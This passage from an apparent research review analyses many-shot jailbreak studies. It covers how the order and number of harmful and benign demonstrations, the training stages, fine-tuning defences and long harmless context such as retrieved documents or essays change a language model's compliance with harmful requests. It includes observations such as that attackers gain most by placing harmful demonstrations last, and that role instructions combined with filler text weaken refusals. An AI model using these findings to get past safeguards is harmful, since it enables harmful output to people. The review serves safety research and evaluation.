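|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful last | 0 | 0 | 0 |
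| Random | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Alternating | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful in the middle | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Harmful first | 48 | 32 | 16 |

When a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, whether the attack worked on Gemma depended largely on their order. Gemma complied with 51.1% of the test requests in the harmful-last order and with 22% to 32% in the other four. It complied with 22.4% when given no demonstrations, so in the least effective order, the 16 harmful demonstrations left its compliance rate about the same. The earlier finding that Gemma complied at more than twice its baseline rate, even when three quarters of the demonstrations were harmless, therefore holds only for the harmful-last order.

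The random order is the most surprising of those four. On average, fewer than three benign exchanges follow the last harmful one, yet Gemma's compliance was at least 19 points lower than in the harmful-last order. A harmful demonstration close to the request was evidently not enough to raise compliance to the harmful-last level. The last 16 exchanges contain about four harmful ones in a random order and 16 in the harmful-last order, which again suggests that compliance depends on the mix over a longer stretch.

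Llama departed from the usual ranking at this fraction. It complied with 19.7% of requests in the harmful-first order, 16.7% in the alternating order and 15.8% in the random order. Dai and Patel suggest that when harmful demonstrations are scarce, scattering them among benign ones weakens them. That could explain the random order, but in the alternating order the harmful demonstrations are all in the first half of the prompt, followed by a long run of benign ones. The differences are also small. If the two replies to each request count as one, harmful-first is 2.1 standard errors above alternating and 2.7 above random, which is weak evidence for a pattern picked out after the fact from many comparisons.

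When three quarters of the demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often in the alternating order (72.5%) than in the harmful-last order (68.3%). Both prompts end with at least 32 harmful exchanges, so one would expect similar results, and the 4.2-point difference may not be meaningful. The paper's conflicting figures for Gemma in the harmful-last order differ by about as much.

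### Do late examples weigh more, or do nearby benign ones protect?

Dai and Patel describe their result as a "recency bias", meaning that later demonstrations influence the model more than earlier ones. But when the number of each kind is fixed, moving the harmful demonstrations away from the request also moves benign ones towards it. Compliance could fall because harmful demonstrations have less influence when they are farther away, because benign ones near the request cue the model to refuse, or for both reasons.

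Fading alone can't explain Llama's results, because it could only lower compliance to the baseline. With 16 harmful demonstrations followed by 48 benign ones, Llama's compliance was 14 points lower than with no demonstrations, so the benign content or the length of the conversation must have made it refuse more often. Fading alone could explain Gemma's results at the same fraction, because its compliance fell only to roughly the baseline.

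A direct test would keep the harmful demonstrations at the start of the prompt and change only the text between them and the request. It would compare 32 benign exchanges with neutral text of the same length that contains no assistant replies. Equal compliance in both versions would suggest that any protection comes from the distance between the harmful demonstrations and the request. Lower compliance after the benign exchanges would show that the exchanges themselves protect. Because long neutral text might affect refusal by itself, the test would also need prompts with each filler and no harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel did not run this comparison.

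### Recency in ordinary in-context learning

Researchers knew about recency bias long before anyone mixed harmless and harmful examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) credits a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues with identifying it and two related biases, one towards the most frequent answer among the examples and the other towards common words.

Coin flips allow a precise measurement, because the ideal response to a series of flips is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models a series of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. After each flip they compared the model's prediction with that of a simple learner, which keeps a running score for heads and another for tails:

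heads score ← γ × heads score + 1 if the flip was heads (otherwise + 0)

The tails score works the same way, and the predicted chance of heads is the heads score divided by the sum of the two. The discount factor γ sets how quickly older flips lose weight. With γ = 1, all flips count equally, and with a smaller γ, each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, which is one of the four models that Dai and Patel tested. A flip ten places before the latest one keeps 28% of its original weight at 0.88 and about 0.05% at 0.47.

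Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, used dice rolls and draws from a bell curve instead of coins. They also found that γ was below 1 in every model and lower after instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite effect of tuning in Mistral-7B, whose γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

The coin-flip value for Llama can't apply directly to whole demonstrations. If each demonstration lost weight as fast as a coin flip does, all the benign demonstrations placed before 8 harmful ones would together have at most about 0.2% of the total weight. Yet the regression on counts implies that 31 benign demonstrations in that position nearly halve Llama's odds of complying. Forgetting may also make more sense for coin flips than for demonstrations, because the coin in these tests did change.

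Later examples also have more influence in tasks closer to normal use. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, compares prompts that differ in where they place the example with the same answer as the test question. Accuracy was up to 47 points lower when that example came first than when it came later.

Models don't always favour the most recent examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three small base models assign invented labels to sentences after seeing labelled examples. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that fetch the right label favoured recent examples, enough on their own to raise a label's odds by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.3 between the first example and the last. But about two dozen other heads made whichever label came last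 less likely. With twelve examples the two effects cancelled out on average, and disabling the opposing heads made the model favour the latest label. Even in the intact model, reordering the examples changed the result considerably for half of the prompts. A similar balance could in principle explain why GPT-OSS showed no order effect, but a general resistance to demonstrations of any kind is a simpler explanation.

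A small minority of examples can also have a large effect without coming last. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to infer a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation links two numbers to a result, from up to eight examples. Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. The drop depended on the corrupted example's position, but they do not claim that the last position was always the most harmful. When the corruption turned a right answer wrong, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. These models could learn the rule only from the examples, whereas a safety-trained model has a strong tendency to refuse before it sees any, so one harmful example among seven benign ones may have a much smaller effect on it.

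The order effects in most of this research look small compared with Dai and Patel's. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten random orders each, on tasks such as sorting news articles and solving mathematics problems. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.0 points when they changed the order and 2.3 points when they changed the examples. But random shuffling almost never produces an extreme order. A shuffle of 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations has a negligible chance of putting all the harmful ones at the end, so an average over shuffles is a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate arrangement. Li and colleagues also found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a typical random order on another. The ranking that Dai and Patel found may likewise differ between kinds of harmful request, but they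 don't report results for each kind separately.

The effect of order could also depend on the number of demonstrations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that adding examples makes order matter less on tasks that need no reasoning, but more on reasoning tasks with worked solutions. Dai and Patel tested order only with 64 demonstrations, so the gaps they found could be larger or smaller with 8 or 256.

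### What this means for the experiment on counts

Dai and Patel added benign demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones and put the benign ones at the start of the prompt, where recency would give them the least influence. The attack dilution they measured in Llama and Gemma is therefore probably smaller than it would be if the benign demonstrations came last. Gemma's results give an idea of the difference. When a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, its compliance was 19 to 29 points lower in the other orders than when the same 48 benign demonstrations came first.

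The result for OLMo needs the most revision. Dai and Patel concluded from the regression that only the number of harmful demonstrations affects how often OLMo complies. But OLMo complied about 13 points less often when 32 benign demonstrations came after the harmful ones than when they came before. The conclusion holds for benign demonstrations at the start of a prompt but may not hold for those near the end. Order made almost no difference for GPT-OSS, so there is no reason here to change its small positive estimate.

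Repeating the count experiment with the benign demonstrations last would measure how much they reduce compliance in that position. It would not separate their protective effect from the effect of distance, because each added exchange would also move the harmful demonstrations further from the request. That distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to make a model safer, and one published defence already puts its single safety demonstration at the end of the prompt. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can also choose the order and would have good reason to put the harmful demonstrations last, so the regression's estimates are most relevant to prompts in that order.

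## How training changes the effect of benign examples

When Dai and Patel added benign demonstrations ahead of the harmful ones, the finished OLMo model's compliance barely changed. But an earlier version of the model complied with the harmful test request more often as the number of benign demonstrations increased. This is the clearest case of amplification in their study, and it disappeared partway through training.

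### One model after three stages of training

The Allen Institute releases OLMo's intermediate versions (checkpoints), so Dai and Patel could repeat the count experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. They used the same kind of prompt, with the benign demonstrations first, and fitted the same regression, in which a positive β₂ means amplification.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | p-value | A 50% compliance rate after adding 31 benign demonstrations |
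|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +0.092 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 58% |
| After DPO | −0.011 | 0.13 | 49% |
| After RLVR (finished model) | −0.012 | 0.11 | 49% |

The last column again assumes natural logarithms. For the SFT version, 0.092 times the logarithm of 32 is 0.32, so the odds of compliance rise by a factor of e^0.32, or 1.38. At that rate, a 50% probability of compliance becomes 58%. The effect is about half as strong as the attack dilution in Llama and Gemma, and nearly three times as strong as the doubtful amplification in GPT-OSS.

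The SFT result is also much firmer than the one for GPT-OSS. Its coefficient is about 13 times its standard error, and would still be more than 4 times the standard error if the true error were three times the reported one. The coefficients before and after DPO need a direct comparison, because a significant result before and a non-significant one after don't prove that anything changed. They differ by 0.103, roughly ten standard errors if the estimates are independent, so something about the model's response to these prompts did change between the two checkpoints.

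RLVR had no such effect. With 32 harmful demonstrations, it lowered the overall compliance rate, but the rate still didn't depend on the number of benign demonstrations.

The SFT result doesn't show whether benign demonstrations counted as much as harmful ones, because Dai and Patel neither reported β₁ for the checkpoints nor ran the fixed-total experiment on them.

### Does preference optimization separate refusal from cooperation?

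Dai and Patel suggest that after SFT, OLMo's refusals were linked to its general cooperativeness. If so, each helpful answer about homework or cooking would make the model more likely to answer the next request, even a harmful one. After DPO, only harmful demonstrations weakened refusal.

DPO might do this because a training pair can contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer to the same request, so the two replies differ in whether the assistant goes along with the harm. Many such pairs could teach a model to base refusal more on the request itself and less on how helpful the conversation has been so far.

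But OLMo's developers chose their pairs differently, using what Ettinger and colleagues call delta learning. A strong model writes the chosen replies and a much weaker one writes the rejected replies. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, these models were Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. The Instruct version, which Dai and Patel tested, was trained on pairs made with an adapted form of this method. Each pair contrasts a better reply with a worse one, which for a harmful request might mean a refusal and an unsafe answer, or a well-written refusal and a clumsy one.

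DPO introduced both new data and a new objective, and either could have removed the amplification. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues added multi-turn conversations to the DPO data. The demonstrations in Dai and Patel's prompts are also earlier turns of a conversation, so training on longer conversations might have been enough to make refusal more stable.

Ettinger and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two explanations for ordinary abilities. They continued SFT on a 7B development version of the reasoning model, using only the chosen replies. Its average over ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which used the same chosen replies together with the rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9, so the contrast between better and worse replies mattered. None of the ten benchmarks measures refusal.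 The equivalent test for refusal would be to continue SFT on the chosen replies from OLMo's DPO data and then measure β₂ again. If the amplification disappeared, the data would explain the change without DPO's objective.

The change in β₂ doesn't seem to be a by-product of DPO making the model more reluctant in general. OLMo's score on its developers' safety evaluation fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, and ended at 89.5 after RLVR. But Ettinger and colleagues didn't use Dai and Patel's prompts, so the score is little evidence of how each version refuses after dozens of demonstrations.

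Length is harder to rule out, because Dai and Patel had no neutral text of the same length for comparison. The SFT version may have refused less reliably in long conversations, whatever their content. In that case, cooperativeness would not explain the amplification, and DPO would have fixed the model's weakness in long conversations.

In their abstract, Dai and Patel call preference optimization (DPO) the critical stage that "prevents" benign demonstrations from increasing harmful compliance. In the results section's takeaway, they say only that it "coincides" with the change, and leave open whether the model's internal representations of refusal and cooperation separated. The second description is better. The evidence comes from one model family and one sequence of training stages, because few developers release their checkpoints. Dai and Patel name base models, RLHF and SFT on refusals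 as subjects for later work.

The comparison also covers only one order of demonstrations, although order clearly mattered in the finished OLMo model. In the SFT version, putting benign demonstrations right before the request might increase compliance more, or it might reduce compliance because the harmful ones would be farther from the request.

### Early attempts to train against many-shot prompts

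In 2024, Anil and colleagues studied whether training can change how a model responds to demonstrations by tracking the power law for harmful demonstrations through the training of Claude models of the time.

Ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning on conversations raised C, the height of the curve, but did not reduce the exponent α. The trained model was less likely to give a harmful answer with no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations increased that likelihood as quickly as before. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme, which could have raised C without any change in safety. Anil and colleagues tested this by adjusting the model's sampling temperature, which controls how extreme its probabilities are, and found the effect too small to explain the rise in C.

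A higher C can still give a lot of protection. If K is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring a harmful answer to a given probability is proportional to C^(1/α). Doubling C then multiplies the number needed by four when α is 0.5 and by about a thousand when α is 0.1. This is why Anil and colleagues considered a lower exponent the better goal. Context windows had grown about 250-fold in little over a year, and at an exponent of 0.5, offsetting that growth would require a sixteenfold rise in C. Attackers can also lower C again by combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks.

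Anil and colleagues then trained a model specifically to resist the attack. Their training prompts contained up to ten demonstrations, pairing harmless or harmful requests with harmless or harmful answers in every combination. Each prompt ended with a harmless or harmful request, and the model was always trained to give a harmless answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these prompts raised C further, but the exponent for harmful answers was largely unchanged in tests with up to 30 demonstrations.

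Reinforcement learning gave the same result. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual safety prompts in RLHF with many-shot prompts and let the reward model penalise harmful answers. C rose and α did not fall, even when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the training prompts. They ran this on a smaller model than the main Claude 2.0, which they called Claude Instant in the April 2024 preprint and a smaller instance of Claude 2.0 in the later conference version.

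### What a flat slope for benign answers means

In the same experiments, SFT did flatten the curve for demonstrations with harmless answers. Before SFT, adding these demonstrations made another harmless answer more likely. With enough SFT, the slope converged to zero, so adding them no longer made a difference. This happened whether the demonstrated requests were harmless or harmful. Demonstrations that give harmless answers to harmful requests are close to refusal demonstrations.

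A natural reading is that the benign demonstrations had become redundant because the model had already learned to give harmless answers, while harmful answers still went against its training. The harmful-count hypothesis rests on the same reasoning, and OLMo's behavior after DPO fits the hypothesis as long as the benign demonstrations come first.

However, benign demonstrations might still make a difference in mixtures. The flat slope doesn't rule this out, because no prompt in these tests contained both benign and harmful demonstrations. The slope could be flat because a harmless answer is already as likely as the model can make it, so another benign demonstration can't raise its probability. Harmful demonstrations lower that probability, and benign ones might then raise it again, which would be attack dilution.

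Anil and colleagues' result is also compatible with amplification, which concerns harmful answers to harmful requests. They measured the probability of a harmless answer to a harmless request after benign demonstrations. Their training data did include harmless answers to harmful requests after benign demonstrations, but the tests they describe do not measure how the model responded to harmful requests in that setting.

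SFT on those training examples could be a simple alternative to DPO. The examples show a model directly that it should not answer a harmful request just because it has answered a run of harmless ones. If this training removed the amplification in OLMo's SFT version, preference optimization would not be the only way to remove it.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope for harmful answers

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with targeted training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Dai and Patel tested, on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which the assistant answered harmful requests or insulted the user, followed by a reply that broke the pattern. Others were ordinary harmless conversations and number sequences to complete, included to preserve the model's general abilities.

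They then tested 100 prompts from each of four sources. The table gives the share of replies that two language models judged inappropriate, averaged over the two judges.

| Kind of prompt | Demonstrations | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 48 | 45% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 48 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 28 | 21.5% | 4% |
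| Harmless requests with insulting answers | 48 | 96.5% | 1.5% |

With no demonstrations, the original model already gave an appropriate reply at least 92% of the time on every source, so the fine-tuning mainly reduced the effect of the demonstrations. In the insult test, it changed the fitted slope from −0.013 to +0.001, so more demonstrations no longer made an insult more likely. On harmful requests from the same source as the training data, the slope became flatter but stayed negative, at −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again on these requests at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token limit in their experiments.

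They attribute the difference from the 2024 result to one feature of their training data. Half of the many-shot examples put the whole false dialogue inside a single user message, with invented labels in place of the model's real role markers. An attacker would have to write it this way if the company running the model removed real markers from user text. They report that without such examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

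The studies' results may also differ because of the number of demonstrations used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the effect of training carried over to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on harmful-request prompts with 8 to 49 demonstrations and tested on at most 48, so their tests didn't go beyond the lengths used in training. It is easier to flatten the slope within that range than beyond it. The two studies also used different models. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore show that fine-tuning can remove most of the effect at lengths included in training, but not whether it would do so at several hundred demonstrations.

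The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests, learned a new pattern from examples equally well and scored about the same on a test of conversation. After a long run of harmless exchanges, neither version replied inappropriately to another harmless request, but both judges preferred the original model's replies more often. One judge preferred the original's reply 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23% of the time, and the other did so 59% and 20% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

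That last test came closest to studying benign demonstrations, but it ended with a harmless request. They kept harmless conversations separate from many-shot attacks in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether benign demonstrations would still protect the fine-tuned Llama, as they protected the original model in Dai and Patel's experiment. The demonstrations might have little effect, because the fine-tuned model already complies with so few harmful requests.

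### Can the developers' training explain why the models differ?

Meta trained Llama 3 against this kind of prompt before release. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, the SFT data included examples of safe behaviour after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, and Meta added a many-shot test to its safety evaluation. The training resembles the targeted SFT that Anil and colleagues had tried. Ackerman and Panickssery's results before further fine-tuning show that it did not make the 8B model immune.

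Llama's training on examples of refusal after unsafe demonstrations is a weak explanation for the attack dilution. This training should reduce the effect of harmful demonstrations, but it gives no obvious reason why adding harmless exchanges should make the model refuse more often. That would be easier to explain if the training data had also contained mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, or long harmless conversations that ended with a refusal.

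Dai and Patel use a similar kind of training to explain the opposite result in GPT-OSS. They hypothesize that OpenAI trained the model to resist harmful demonstrations but perhaps not mixtures of harmful and benign ones, which could leave it slightly more compliant as benign demonstrations accumulate. They cite no account of OpenAI's training to support this. If Meta's data also lacked mixtures, the same reasoning predicts amplification in Llama, but Dai and Patel found strong attack dilution there. The amplification in GPT-OSS is also so small and uncertain that it may not be a real effect.

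OLMo's training history doesn't explain why β₂ differs between the models. DPO, or the data that came with it, brought OLMo's β₂ from +0.092 to about zero, so preference optimization might explain why a finished model shows no amplification. But β₂ is well below zero for Llama and Gemma, and the OLMo comparison doesn't show what would lower it that far. Size alone can't be the reason, because Gemma and OLMo have almost the same number of parameters but very different coefficients.

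Because the four finished models differ in many ways, starting from one model and changing only the training examples would be more informative. Ackerman and Panickssery's method would suit this well, because the original Llama already has a measured β₂ of −0.178. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on many-shot attacks alone and another on attacks mixed with benign exchanges, then repeat the count experiment on both. If Dai and Patel's explanation for GPT-OSS is right, β₂ should move towards amplification in the first copy but not in the second.

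## When harmless context alone weakens refusal

In Dai and Patel's count experiment, benign demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more often. But a year earlier, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported that harmless demonstrations weakened the same model's refusals, and that harmful ones had less effect. They concluded that a prompt's length matters more than its content. Their detailed results support this for two models at the longest prompts, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave most of its harmful answers after fairly short prompts. Their prompts also opened with an instruction meant to override safety training, so the context was not entirely harmless.

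### Prompts full of harmful, harmless and meaningless text

Kim and colleagues filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of material, about as much text as a novel, and ended each one with a harmful request. They tested open-weight models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The demonstrations averaged about 250 tokens, so 512 of them filled the longest prompts. The main comparison used four sets:

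- The harmful demonstrations came from public safety datasets.
- The benign ones came from OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers for training models.
- The mixed set was half harmful and half benign.
- The meaningless set had the same question-and-answer layout but contained only "Lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler.

To find clear cases for the test requests, the researchers tried candidates on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, dropped the ones that got an answer, and kept 50. GPT-4o then classified each reply in the experiment as harmful or not, with 96% accuracy on a sample of 500 exchanges.

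These prompts began with an instruction to play a role without the model's usual restrictions. With this instruction but no demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only one of the 50 requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer when demonstrations followed the instruction.

| Demonstrations (approximate tokens) | Harmful | Mixed | Benign | Meaningless |
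|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (500) | 10 | 28 | 20 | 30 |
| 8 (2,000) | 0 | 16 | 22 | 40 |
| 32 (8,000) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| 128 (32,000) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 512 (128,000) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Benign demonstrations led to more harmful answers than the same number of harmful demonstrations did, at every number up to 64. The gap was much wider in Llama-3.1-70B, where eight benign demonstrations raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 90% and eight harmful ones raised it only to 4%. In the Qwen models, neither kind consistently led to more harmful answers than the other.

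With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, and the peak of 22% has a standard error of about six points. The researchers ran every test five times, reordering the demonstrations each time, but all five runs with eight benign demonstrations gave exactly 22%. The repeats therefore provide little evidence of how the rate would change with other demonstrations or requests.

Kim and colleagues infer that the models develop a general tendency to respond, whatever the content, rather than learning a harmful pattern from the prompt. This explanation is close to the total-count hypothesis, but another of their tests makes it doubtful. They filled the prompt with essays by Paul Graham, and after about 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 44% of the requests, twice its peak with benign demonstrations. The essays contain no requests or assistant replies, so they can't demonstrate compliance.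 Something else must have weakened refusal, and it may have done so with the benign demonstrations too.

### Does length matter more than content?

The best evidence that prompt length weakens refusal comes from three sets of harmful demonstrations: 128 long ones, 512 of medium length and 2,048 short ones. Each set totaled about 128,000 tokens. With the complete sets, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 92%, 87% and 64% of requests. With 128 demonstrations from each set, the rates were 92%, 4% and 2%, because only the long ones reached the full length. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to at least 80% of requests with every complete set. For these two models, total length mattered more than the number of demonstrations.

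That experiment compares prompt length with the number of demonstrations, but all its demonstrations were harmful. Comparing length with content requires prompts of the same length that contain different material. The next table compares such prompts at the longest length, again with the role instruction and in percentages.

| Model | No demonstrations | Harmful | Mixed | Benign | Meaningless | Essays |
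|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 85 | 68 | 33 | 76 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 87 | 50 | 71 | 10 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Content made a large difference in the two models that responded strongly to long prompts. Llama-3.1-70B's rate ranged from 15% to 85% at the same length, depending on the content. Its rate was also far higher with harmful demonstrations than with benign ones, which contradicts the paper's statement that benign demonstrations did better in Llama models at all lengths. In the other four models, the rate with demonstrations was close to or below the rate without them. Qwen2.5-14B refused much more often after 128,000 tokens of any kind than after the role instruction alone.

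Refusal also doesn't weaken steadily as prompts grow. Kim and colleagues describe three phases, in which refusal weakens at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, recovers, and weakens again near the maximum length. Llama-3.1-8B showed no second weak point. Its attack success rate with benign demonstrations peaked at about 2,000 tokens and fell back to zero by 32,000. This decline is the opposite of what we would expect if length itself weakened refusal.

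The sudden rise in the other two models may have to do with their context windows being nearly full. All the models in the table have a window of about 128,000 tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a nearly full window from the effect of a prompt that long. Running the same prompts on a similar model with a much larger window would separate the two.

### The base model showed the reverse pattern

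Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful demonstrations made it give more harmful answers, but benign ones did not. The instruction-tuned version was more resistant than the base version to harmful demonstrations and less resistant to benign ones. The researchers suggest that current safety training may trade one weakness for the other.

Meta's training against many-shot prompts may have made the finished model more likely to refuse when a prompt contains a run of harmful exchanges, but not when the exchanges are harmless. This would explain why harmful demonstrations did so badly, but not why a few harmless ones were worse than none.

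The other half of the reversal is harder to interpret. A base model has had no refusal training, so its low rate after benign demonstrations can hardly be a defence in the usual sense. The model may have continued in the style of the harmless answers before it, in which case instruction tuning did not remove a protection. The comparison covers only the first and last versions, so it can't show which stage of training caused the change.

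### Why the two studies of Llama-3.1-8B disagree

Prompt length doesn't explain the conflict with Dai and Patel, whose longest prompts could reach roughly 64,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues saw benign demonstrations weaken refusal in this model at lengths well within that range.

The role instruction is a better candidate, since Dai and Patel describe nothing like it in their prompts. Kim and colleagues report no test of benign demonstrations without an adversarial instruction, so their data don't show that harmless exchanges alone would weaken Llama-3.1-8B's refusal. They did try an ordinary, harmless instruction, but they report results only for harmful demonstrations. With those, the model gave no harmful answers at any number of demonstrations from 1 to 512.

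The instruction could also explain the rise and fall in the first table. When the instruction comes right before the request, Llama nearly always refuses, perhaps because the combination is easy to recognise as an attack. A little unrelated text in between might make the attack less obvious while the instruction still has some influence. After tens of thousands of tokens, that influence might be gone. Essays and Latin filler would then work as well as helpful answers, which is roughly what happened. Nobody has tested this explanation, but leaving the instruction out would be an easy way to do it.

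The choice of test requests also matters. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that the models had refused, so their rates start near zero and can hardly fall. Any change to the prompt that flips a few borderline requests will look like a loss of safety, because flips from compliance to refusal can't show up. Dai and Patel didn't select requests this way, and Llama's rate, which started at about a third, could rise or fall.

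The same floor makes it impossible to see whether benign demonstrations dilute the attack. In the first table, eight harmful demonstrations give a rate of 0%, so adding benign ones can't lower it. However, when Kim and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer, as Anil and colleagues had done, it rose steadily with more harmful demonstrations, even though Llama-3.1-8B almost never gave such an answer.

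In Llama-3.1-70B, where harmful demonstrations did work at full length, the results look more like Dai and Patel's. The rate fell from 85% to 68% when half of the demonstrations were benign, and to 33% when all of them were. This shows that the model responded to the difference between the two kinds, but it doesn't prove that the benign ones protected the model, because the total number of demonstrations was fixed and each benign one replaced a harmful one.

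Other differences probably matter less, or matter in ways that are harder to predict:

- **Source of the harmful demonstrations.** Llama may have met some of the public examples in safety training. Kim and colleagues suggest that novelty could explain why they found no benefit from varied topics when Anil and colleagues did. Dai and Patel also took their requests from a public collection, but had a model write new answers. Novelty can only explain why the harmful demonstrations were weak, though. Even that is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues also built single-topic sets, some with new answers from an uncensored model, and none raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate above about 15%.
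- **Format.** Dai and Patel presented the demonstrations as real earlier turns of a chat. Kim and colleagues wrote them as a plain transcript with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". If benign demonstrations work by showing the model that it has been behaving as an ordinary assistant, real turns should be the more convincing evidence. Neither team tried the same demonstrations in both formats.
- **Measure.** One study counts harmful replies and the other counts replies that don't refuse, but the gap is smaller than it sounds. The instructions to GPT-4o state that the requests are almost always harmful and ask it to determine whether the model accepted or rejected them. The main difference concerns evasive or garbled replies, which count as compliance for Dai and Patel and which GPT-4o could have rated safe.

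One study found that benign demonstrations weaken an attack made of harmful demonstrations, while the other found that a moderate amount of almost any text can help an adversarial instruction succeed. Both findings could be true of the same model, since the studies mostly answer different questions. The missing measurement is how Llama-3.1-8B responds to benign demonstrations alone, without the role instruction, on requests that weren't selected for being refused. Dai and Patel included prompts of this kind in their fixed-total experiment but don't discuss how the results compare with the zero-demonstration baseline.

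### Harmless documents

Other researchers have tested harmless context without demonstrations. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs. They told the models to answer only from those paragraphs, and used automatic judges to rate the safety of the paragraphs and the answers.

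The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the models. The last column covers only the questions (about 95%) for which the judges found all five paragraphs safe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 |

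Refusal weakened in most models, though hardly at all in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma's improvement is misleading, because with documents in the prompt it also refused 22% of harmless questions. Adding more paragraphs tended to increase the risk, but a single one was enough to change a model's behaviour, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. An and colleagues found that models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. One, for example, used a passage about police tracking devices to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, models added information from outside the documents, despite instructions not to. The researchers suspect that safety training had not prepared the models for summarizing documents.

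Their design changes several things at once, because the prompt with documents is longer, stays close to the harmful topic and sets a different task. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these factors. They asked 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contains the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random documents on safe subjects. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges rated it unsafe.

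All five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, gave the fewest unsafe answers with the random documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone isn't enough to make these models unsafe. With documents on the same topic, the rate of unsafe answers from Llama, Gemma and Ministral returned to roughly the rate without documents, or stayed below it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose well above the rate without documents. In one case, Qwen's response included a statement that the documents lacked the information, but still gave a harmful answer.

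This effect looks milder than the one An and colleagues found, perhaps because the new benchmark removes the document that contains the answer. A judge can rate a paragraph as safe even when it helps a model answer a harmful question, and some of the earlier increase may have come from such paragraphs.

The good result with random documents needs qualifying, however, because many of the refusals were statements that the documents contained nothing on the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count these separately, since failing to find an answer is different from declining to give it. They also didn't vary the length of the documents, so their conclusion applies to the prompts they used and may not hold at 128,000 tokens.

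### Long agent tasks and refusals that have nothing to do with harm

The widest range of lengths comes from tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks and placed up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. The prompts contained no demonstrations, harmful or benign.

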